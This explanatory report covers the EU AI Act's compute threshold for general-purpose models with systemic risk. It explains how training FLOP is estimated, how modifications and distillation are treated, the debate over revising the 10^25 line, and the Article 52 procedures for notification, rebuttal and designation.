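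Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that relies on scored attempts at tasks, leads instead to estimates that are too low. A developer that takes D from its pre-training text leaves out all of this compute. Even one that adds the parameter updates may forget the attempts, which can take far more compute. Erben and colleagues cite the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. The imbalance is smaller for language models because they do not normally search through future positions, but the attempts still count under the Commission's general rule.

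Leaving post-training out of a compute estimate used to make little difference. Erben and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that reasons step by step, used about 20% of its total compute for post-training. Epoch AI wrote later that year that compute for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total at the leading companies.

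Poor records of experiments can make the total too high or too low. A developer that calculates compute from all the hours its cluster ran will include trial runs and evaluations that it could have left out. But a trial run's compute counts if the run produced weights or data that later went into the model, and a developer with no record of the run will leave that compute out. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because it is simple and reveals little about a model's design. However, it cannot show which activity used the compute, which matters because only some activities count under the Commission's list. It also misses work done on other companies' machines, such as generating synthetic data that a developer buys from a rival's model.

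Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission lets developers leave out the extra two, but a hardware count that includes them will be a third too high. The total will be half what it should be if a developer counts a combined multiplication and addition, which chips often perform in one step, as a single operation.

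Distillation causes disagreement about the rule itself. It trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student is often far more capable than its own training compute suggests. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that retained 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, so a student trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP stays under the EU threshold even if its teacher took 2 × 10^26. The annex expressly includes the compute the teacher uses to produce non-public synthetic data for the student, and the general rule seems to cover the compute for the teacher's other outputs for the student.

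*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that the training compute of a distilled or quantised model includes that of the original model. (Quantising means storing a finished model's weights less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run.) This is right for a quantised version from the same provider, since the weights come from the same pre-training run and the Commission regards both versions as one model. It conflicts with the annex for a distilled model, or student, that starts from fresh weights. If the developer instead starts the student from a cut-down copy of the original model's weights, the original's training compute does count, because that training produced the weights the student starts from.

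### When a company modifies someone else's model

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as a sign of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For the 405-billion-parameter model, the threshold is a third of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A bank that fine-tunes the model on 100 billion tokens of financial text uses 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9), or about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than 1% of the original training compute, so the bank does not become a provider. To exceed the threshold, it would have to train on more than 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the original 15.6 trillion, because the number of parameters stays the same.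 The Commission chose a relative threshold because a fixed one would be easier to exceed with a large model than with a small one, even with the same fine-tuning data.

If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant line:

- For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

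The substitute limits can be much stricter than the ordinary one. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the ordinary limit is a third of the original model's training compute, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that could not find out the original training compute would face a limit 63 times lower, which it would pass after training on about 80 billion tokens. Companies may therefore benefit from asking the original provider for the compute figure, or at least the token count.

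A company that becomes a provider in this way has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data. But if the modified model has systemic risk, the company takes on the full duties, including notification. When a company fine-tunes a model through the original provider's servers, it may be unclear which of them modified the model. The Commission decides case by case and pays attention to who controls the weights.

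The Commission admits that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute. That threshold may also be too high to catch some significant changes. Epoch AI describes how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to raise a model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, with about a fifth of the compute used for pre-training. If another company had done this to DeepSeek's model, it would have stayed below the indicative threshold despite an obvious change in capabilities. The Commission could still rely on the underlying test of significant change, but the company would have had little warning.

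The one-third rule and the 10^25 line also seem to leave a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The modified model has then taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. But the original provider stayed below 10^25, and the modifier added less than a third of the original compute, so on the indicative figures neither has to notify the Commission.

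### How outsiders estimate undisclosed figures

Many developers publish neither the size of their models nor the amount of training data, so journalists, researchers and officials rely on estimates. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes the largest public collection, a database of more than 3,700 models. *Estimation*, also from Epoch AI, explains that its staff use the developer's published total if there is one. Otherwise they prefer to count operations from the architecture, because they usually have to guess the utilisation when they use the hardware method. They can sometimes apply the hardware method to a single published sentence. For example, OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, one of its ImageGPT models, took roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip, or the equivalent on many. Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format, in which the chip's peak is 125 trillion FLOP per second, and a utilisation of 30%, which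 gave 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

When a company discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, its staff fit a curve to the scores of models with known compute, then read off how much compute a model with the observed score would probably have needed. This method overestimates the compute of a distilled model, which scores better than its own compute would predict.

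Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far off they could be, using ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges are wide compared with the 30% that the Commission expects of providers:

| Grade | Range | Lowest estimate that keeps the whole range above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^26 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

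Epoch AI classes its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, as speculative because it had to infer the training time and hardware from second-hand reports. Its totals also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, so even a perfect estimate could be lower than the figure a provider must report to the Commission.

Officials have better access than outsiders, but they also start from the developer's own figure. *FLOP around and find out*, an essay on verifying compute limits between rival countries, notes that today's thresholds depend entirely on developers' self-reporting. Erben and colleagues suggest measures such as comparing the results of the two methods, asking cloud companies how much computing time they sold, and protecting employees who expose false figures. They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, although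 distillation could explain this without false reporting.

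## How well a compute threshold works, and how it can be changed

Regulators use compute thresholds to identify models that could do serious harm, but the thresholds measure only how much arithmetic went into training. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, describe three links between training compute and risk. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on useful tasks. And a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Because these links are imprecise, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they still consider it the best available way to decide which models to examine more closely.

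### The argument in 2024

The reasons for using a compute threshold were mostly practical. A developer can calculate training compute from its plans, long before it has a finished model to test. Cloud companies could confirm the figure without seeing how the model works. The threshold is also hard to evade, because with a given set of algorithms, using less compute produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can lower a model's score on a particular test without giving up much real capability.

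Training also costs more as compute increases, which keeps universities and small companies below the threshold. Assuming an optimistic $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run. The Commission's figure for a 10^25 model is higher, at tens of millions of euros. This protection weakens over time, because the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

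Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to serve only as a first filter. They thought a model that crosses it should face notification, evaluation and a risk assessment, and that its safeguards should depend on the results. The EU's Digital Services Act already does something similar by requiring online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. False alarms are tolerable with this kind of filter, since the provider of a harmless model above the threshold just has to do some paperwork and testing. Misses are more serious, because nobody has to examine a dangerous model that stays below it.

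In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker concentrated on the models that thresholds miss. She called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes. Better algorithms, distillation and fine-tuning all let a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. A developer can also spend more computation when people use the model, which does not count as training. In best-of-n sampling, for example, the model answers a question many times and a program picks the best answer, so a hundred attempts take a hundred times the computation.

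Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked what thresholds are for, and that more efficient algorithms are ordinary progress, not evasion. That argument doesn't address the concern that thresholds will become outdated. They mostly agreed with Hooker about that, and wanted regulators to update thresholds and add other measures over time. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual.

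They also recommended counting only pre-training compute, because post-training was then such a small share of the total, but this advice soon became outdated. In a 2025 study, Erben, Heim and two colleagues recommended including post-training, and acknowledged that a year earlier they would probably not have foreseen the growth in its share.

### The evidence since then

Among models of about the same age, compute and capability still correlate fairly well. While compiling a list of models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from test scores on language models whose compute was known. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is accurate enough to tell a 10^24 FLOP model from a 10^26 FLOP model, but not to determine which side of a threshold a nearby model is on. Two models below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP scored as if they were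 above it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, and a Llama 3 model trained with 6.3 × 10^24 scored like one trained with 2 × 10^25.

Epoch AI did not try this on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores also depend on how much computation they use to answer. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, whose mathematics score rose sharply with a modest amount of reinforcement learning, is not among the 33 models on Epoch AI's list.

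Compute predicts overall ability better than it predicts single skills. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a standard set of mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% with about 2% more compute. Developers had previously needed models with about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Small models improved this way still seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones. That is partly reassuring for a law about general-purpose models, unless the skill that improves is dangerous.

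Nobody knows how fast algorithmic progress makes a fixed compute threshold outdated. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), estimates of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year range from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 5.3. If the slower rate had held for the three years since negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP then would take about 1.7 × 10^24 now. At the faster rate, it would take less than 7 × 10^22, which is below even the Commission's indicative line for a general-purpose model. Better estimates would require experiments at the largest scale, which Erben and colleagues describe as prohibitively expensive.

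Large training runs remain worthwhile despite efficiency gains, because the leading companies have tended to use those gains to build still larger models. Mowshowitz attributes Claude Mythos Preview's lead in hacking partly to its size, a recent sign that scale still matters. But computation after training is growing quickly. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general.

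Other developers also catch up quickly. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best openly downloadable model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Its score matched those of the leading closed models six to seven months earlier. The comparison does not include training compute, so it cannot show whether Z.ai needed a smaller training run. But it suggests that a threshold aimed at the most advanced models needs frequent revision.

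The link between capability and harm is the hardest to measure. Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. This evidence is thin because the polls span only three months and survey individuals, which leaves out attacks on companies. Still, the result fits Heim and Koessler's point that risk also depends on defences and on who wants to attack.

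This evidence supports using compute to find models that probably need examining, but it gives little support for assuming that a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP needs no examination.

### How many models are above the line

When negotiators chose the 10^25 threshold, only four known models exceeded it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how that number will grow. The table combines counts from Epoch AI's data with the paper's median forecasts and 90% ranges, and with Epoch AI's own median forecast for the higher threshold. All figures are running totals.

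| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's forecast above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 (count) | 4 | 0 | |
| End of 2024 (count) | 24 | 0 | |
| April 2025 (count) | 30 | 2 | |
| Mid-2025 (count) | 33 | 2 | |
| End of 2025 (forecast) | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | about 10 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | about 30 |
| End of 2027 (forecast) | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | about 80 |
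| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | |

These counts are uncertain. Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but that might be above it. Eight of the 33 models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, so more than two may have passed 10^26. xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, are the two with estimates above that level. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, so it cannot have been one of the two counted in April.

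The forecast for 10^25 has held up so far, although the mid-2025 list covers only its first months. The list grew by nine models in about half a year, which is slightly slower than the median forecast of 22 more in all of 2025 but well within the range. The evidence for 2026 is more indirect. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months, which agrees with the median forecast of 32 more during the year.

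The later figures may be too high. Kumar and Manning assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's sales data show the total power of newly sold AI chips growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Kumar and Manning's ranges contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weaker test than it seems because they had fitted their model to data that included those years. Erben and colleagues' projections for August 2025 to August 2026 range from 25 models to 2,007, depending on the method.

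The number of models that the EU has to supervise will differ from any of these totals. Some developers release their models only in China, where the Act's duties do not apply. A company that modifies a model heavily enough can become a provider itself, but the forecasts leave out such models. There are far fewer companies than models. Twelve developers made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

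### Changing the number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act needs no new legislation. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the text, and Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months. A delegated act adopted in December 2026 would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

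Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that could justify changing the threshold. Algorithmic improvements let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford large training runs, so more models exceed the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

The Act's definitions support raising the threshold. Crossing it creates a presumption that a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models. That is hard to believe of a model trained today with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even allowing for better algorithms, because Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about twice as much compute. The largest training runs have historically grown four- to five-fold a year. If the threshold had risen at that rate since December 2023, it would now be between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

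There is also political pressure to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local companies. France's Mistral is the only European developer on Epoch AI's list. Its two models there have an estimated training compute of 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^26 would exempt both. Experts with no such interest also wanted the threshold revised. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now works on AI safety, supported both a revision and a mechanism for rebutting the presumption.

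The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 about updating the threshold. It preferred to handle this separately from its wider simplification of EU digital law, and the 2026 amendment did not change Article 51. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the lower priorities, which suggests that the Commission wanted to settle the threshold before working on alternatives. In April, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one.

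The review appears to be unfinished. The European Commission's page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP and says it "is currently under review". Until a delegated act changing the threshold takes effect, a provider with a model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission, even if an increase seems likely.

The most detailed proposals come from outside experts, in six studies that the Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) published that October. The studies cover subjects including training compute, capabilities, safety benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches. They give the experts' own opinions and do not bind the Commission. In the study on compute, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that it covers roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

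### Other ways to draw the line

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have excluded 23 of the 25 models with numerical compute estimates on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, leaving too few for Erben and colleagues' purpose. Kumar and Manning's median forecast puts 24 models above that threshold by the end of 2026, which is already too many. The threshold Erben and colleagues recommend would therefore suit their target for about a year, so the twice-yearly reviews matter more than the choice of 10^26.

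A threshold that moves with the largest models would need less revision. Kumar and Manning considered setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run and forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028. In mid-2025, Grok-3 would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25, would have fallen below it despite being one of the most widely used models in the world. The main weakness of a moving threshold is that one company's large run can release its competitors from their duties. Erben and colleagues add that developers could not plan around such a threshold and might time their disclosures to shift it.

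Neither change would cover an efficient model like R1. One remedy is to count "effective compute", which adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. The difficulty is that the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 for yearly progress.

Capability tests measure what the Act is concerned with more directly than training compute does. Article 51(1)(a) already classifies a model by its capabilities, "including indicators and benchmarks", and the Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act. The classified US test of hacking ability also assesses models by what they can do. A test can identify a small model with a dangerous skill, but only after training and only if it covers that skill. Models also rank differently on different tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led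 Epoch AI's overall capabilities index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering.

A threshold based on the number of users would cover popular models of any size. EU AI Act recital 111 allows thresholds to take the number of users into account, and the Joint Research Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* offers a way to measure it. The study addresses harms such as bias, which become systemic because many people use the same model. But nobody can count a model's users before its release, and a model that a company keeps for internal use may never have many.

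The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes keeping the present category and adding a third tier above it, with its own compute threshold and a presumption of "severe systemic risk". This would let the EU set stricter requirements for the few largest models while keeping the existing ones for the rest, though it would still rely on compute to identify the largest models.

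Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, proposes a more radical change. It would attach the duties to the developer, using a trigger such as annual spending on AI research and development. This would cover everything a large developer does, including models that it uses only internally or whose training it splits into several smaller runs.

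| Trigger | What it would catch | What it would miss | How the EU could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | The largest training runs | Efficient models, and large ones just below the line | Delegated act |
| A tenth of the largest run | New models close to the largest | Efficient models, and older ones still in wide use | Repeated delegated acts; it is unclear whether one could replace the number with a formula |
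| Capability tests | Models of any size that do well on the tests | Models still in training, and skills without a test | Already possible; a delegated act can add benchmarks |
| Number of users | Widely used models of any size | New models and internal ones | Already a ground for designating individual models |
| Size of the developer | All of a large company's models | Capable models from small companies | New legislation |

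The Act's duties depend on how each model is classified, so only Parliament and the Council could base the rules on developers instead. Such a rule would have given the Commission at most 12 companies to watch in mid-2025 rather than 33 models, if it had covered the same developers. A small company that trained a very capable model cheaply would fall outside the rule until its spending grew, so the Commission would still need a way to assess individual models in such cases.

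## Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

Officials cannot see how much computing a company uses, so the AI Act requires providers to report their own models. Article 52 contains the procedure, which the European Commission's *Article 52* page reproduces as it stood in July 2026. If a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it belongs in the systemic-risk category, and the provider has to notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model of any size, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel.

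Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model is classified by its high-impact capabilities, and training compute above a set threshold only creates a presumption that it has them. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, would therefore qualify without a Commission decision if it matched the capabilities of the best models. In practice, the European Commission does not expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or take on the extra duties unless it has designated their model.

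### When to notify

The provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". Because providers plan their compute in advance, under the Commission's guidelines they should notify based on the estimate they make before the large pre-training run.

The 69-day run on 16,384 chips from the earlier example would pass 10^25 FLOP after 18 days. If the provider finished its estimate the day before the run began, it would have to notify by day 13, while the model was still below the threshold. A provider that started counting the two weeks only when the model crossed the threshold would notify on day 32, almost three weeks late. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, the model would cross after about three days, so even a notification made on time could arrive after the crossing.

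The guidelines set a lower bar than the Act for what the provider has to know, calling for notification once it can "reasonably foresee" that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. If a training plan could end at 8 × 10^24 or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on early results, the provider could argue that it does not yet know whether the model will cross the threshold. Only the Court of Justice could settle the point. Notifying early is safer, since the Commission can fine a provider that fails to notify.

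A provider whose first estimate was below the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that its model meets the threshold, even long after release.

Providers that were training or planning such a model on 2 August 2025, for release after that date, had until 16 August to notify the Commission. The Commission promised some patience with the more complex duties in the first year, but described notification as straightforward and expected it without further delay. It is disputed whether the notification duty covers a model still in testing.

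The provider may be a different company from the one that trained the model. A company that has a model developed for it and markets it under its own name is the provider, and for a consortium it is usually the coordinator. A website that only hosts someone else's model is not its provider. If a developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market, but another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the second company becomes the provider. It would have to notify the Commission about a model it did not train, and might have to estimate the compute figure from outside.

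### What to send

The notification can be short. The provider gives its compute estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how it made the estimate, including any approximations. The Commission allows a 30% margin, so the true figure in that example could be from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. The guidelines call for test results only if the provider wants to contest the classification. The Commission has a dedicated email address for notifications and offers practical guidance.

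### Contesting the presumption

Under Article 52(2), the provider can argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk although it crosses the threshold. The most promising argument is that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, because the Act defines systemic risks as specific to those capabilities.

The burden of proof is on the provider. It should submit what it knows about the model's capabilities at the time, including benchmark results. Before training ends, it can submit forecasts instead, for example by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe:

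- the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training examples
- how they selected and processed the data, and which training techniques they used
- the types of input and output, the tools they expect the model to use, and how much text it can take in at once

The Commission then assesses whether the arguments are substantiated well enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. It compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. In December 2026, a provider would have a good case on both counts if its model had used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and scored far below the leading models on tests. If the model had used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the provider would have to explain why that much compute had not produced better scores.

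The Act treats a successful rebuttal as an exception, but more providers have grounds for one as the threshold ages. The chairs of the group that drafted the Code of Practice's safety chapter wrote, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, because the legal definition depends on matching the most advanced models. While the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, a rebuttal is the main way for a provider to avoid those duties if its model is above the threshold but well behind the most advanced ones.

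A provider can also concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it presents no systemic risk. This is much harder, because the Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to exclude a model from the category. Safeguards can still help the provider meet its duty to reduce the risk. The guidelines give no example of such an argument that would succeed.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision. Contesting the classification does not suspend the extra duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. A provider that expects to win therefore has good reason to submit its case early,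 using forecasts if necessary. The Commission may consider later evidence, such as final test scores, and its decision can include conditions for reassessing the model.

The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, or if it learns that the information was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

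### Designation by the Commission

If a provider fails to notify the Commission as required, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(1). The duties then apply from the day the model met the threshold. Under Article 52(4), the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In that case, the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. The Commission has been able to make both kinds of designation since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines.

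For a decision under Article 52(4), the Commission has to consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the first of them, which concern how the developer built the model. The full list covers:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens
- training compute, which the Commission can also gauge from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training
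- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is, how well it adapts to new tasks and which tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high from 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The Annex does not rank or weight the criteria, and its only numerical threshold is 10,000 business users. Recital 111, as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, calls for an "overall assessment". The Commission could therefore designate a small distilled model because it performs almost as well as the model it was distilled from, or a modest chatbot model because millions of people use it. The Commission has also indicated that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

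This flexibility makes it hard for providers to predict whether the Commission will designate a model that is below the compute threshold. The Commission can specify the criteria in a delegated act, but it gave this work low priority for 2026 in the internal note that LexisNexis described.

The scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under Article 90, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. It must give its reasons and the provider's point of contact. The Commission can then choose to investigate after informing the board of member-state representatives.

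According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can have up to 60 members, and the Commission appointed it on 1 June 2026. Until then, for the first ten months of the duties, the Commission could designate models only on its own initiative. The European Commission's page on the panel records a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents involving loss of control of models. An alert from the panel about a model already in the category would not lead to a new designation, but it could prompt the Commission to investigate.

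### Asking for reassessment

The provider of a model designated under Article 52(4) can ask the Commission to reassess the designation once six months have passed since the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

| How the model enters the category | When the extra duties begin | How the provider can contest it under Article 52 |
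|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies the Commission that compute exceeds or will exceed 10^25 FLOP | When the model meets the threshold | By sending arguments with the notification |
| The Commission designates a model that the provider failed to report | When the model met the threshold, even if that was long before the decision | No express right to reassessment |
| The Commission designates a model using Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | By requesting reassessment after six months |

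Providers have no right to request reassessment of models classified under the compute presumption. Such a model may be among the most capable when its provider notifies the Commission and well behind a year later, but Article 52 sets no fixed date for the provider to reopen the classification. The provider would have to rely on the Commission being willing to consider new information, or on the threshold being raised.

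### The list of models

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no deadline for the first version. The Commission does not appear to have published a list or announced any designations. In late October 2026, its page on Article 52 linked to the guidelines but not to any list.

A company that modifies another company's model and cannot find out or estimate the original training compute has to use one of the Commission's two substitute limits. The limit for models with systemic risk is a hundred times higher than the other. Because there is no list, the company has to ask the original provider which limit applies, or guess.

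### When a model's life begins

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Later work on the model by the provider, or by others on the provider's behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, but earlier experimental runs are not.

This starting point is hard to reconcile with the rule on when the extra duties begin. Under the guidelines, a provider should assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, which starts on the first day of the training run. But the duties apply only once the model meets the threshold, which in the earlier example happens on day 18. A cautious provider would start on the first day, since it already expects the model to cross the threshold.

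The Commission chose this broad definition because providers keep changing their models after release. Most changes are small, but some are large enough for the provider to sell the result under a new name, and the Commission considers it hard at present to define how much change makes a new model. Basing the definition on a single pre-training run gives providers a clear rule, but it makes the classification difficult for outsiders to check. The Commission acknowledges that determining whether a release is a new model may require unpublished technical details.

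Researchers ran into this difficulty when they checked the summaries of training content that providers have to publish. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that they found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if it was built on Luna, but the researchers could not tell whether it was. They plan to treat such releases as separate models in future assessments, which could lead them to report a breach where the Commission sees none.

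### Models from before August 2025

The definition of a model also determines who benefits from the Act's transitional period. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated after the 2026 amendment, still include this rule. Article 111(3), which sets the deadline, makes no exception for notification, so the same deadline appears to apply to that duty.

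The transitional period covers a model's whole lifecycle, including later versions. Suppose a company first sold a model in the EU in June 2025 and releases a much better version under a new name in December 2026. If the new version comes from the same pre-training run, the company still has until August 2027 to comply. If it comes from a new run, the duties apply immediately. Until August 2027, the rule favours companies that keep improving an old model over those that train a new one.

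Providers of these older models do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn material if doing so is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify such cases in their copyright policy and their summary of training content. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to confirm which of their models already have to comply and to document their reasoning. The most useful records for this are probably the start date of each large pre-training run and the date the resulting model first became available in the EU.

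### Open-source models

The Act exempts providers of open-source models from three duties, unless the model has systemic risk. They do not have to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- supply documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere

None of the three exemptions applies to a model with systemic risk, however freely the provider shares it. Every provider also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content, even if its model has no systemic risk, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it.

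Many downloadable models do not qualify for the exemptions. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission does not accept licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. It accepts narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and do not discriminate.

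An open-source model can lose its exemptions after release if further training takes it over 10^25 FLOP. The provider then needs technical documentation that also covers the original training, which is difficult to reconstruct if it kept few records. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments against the classification, the exemptions should apply again.

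## Evaluating a model under the AI Act

A provider whose model has systemic risk takes on four duties in addition to those for every general-purpose model. The first paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming)
- assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, including their sources
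- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack

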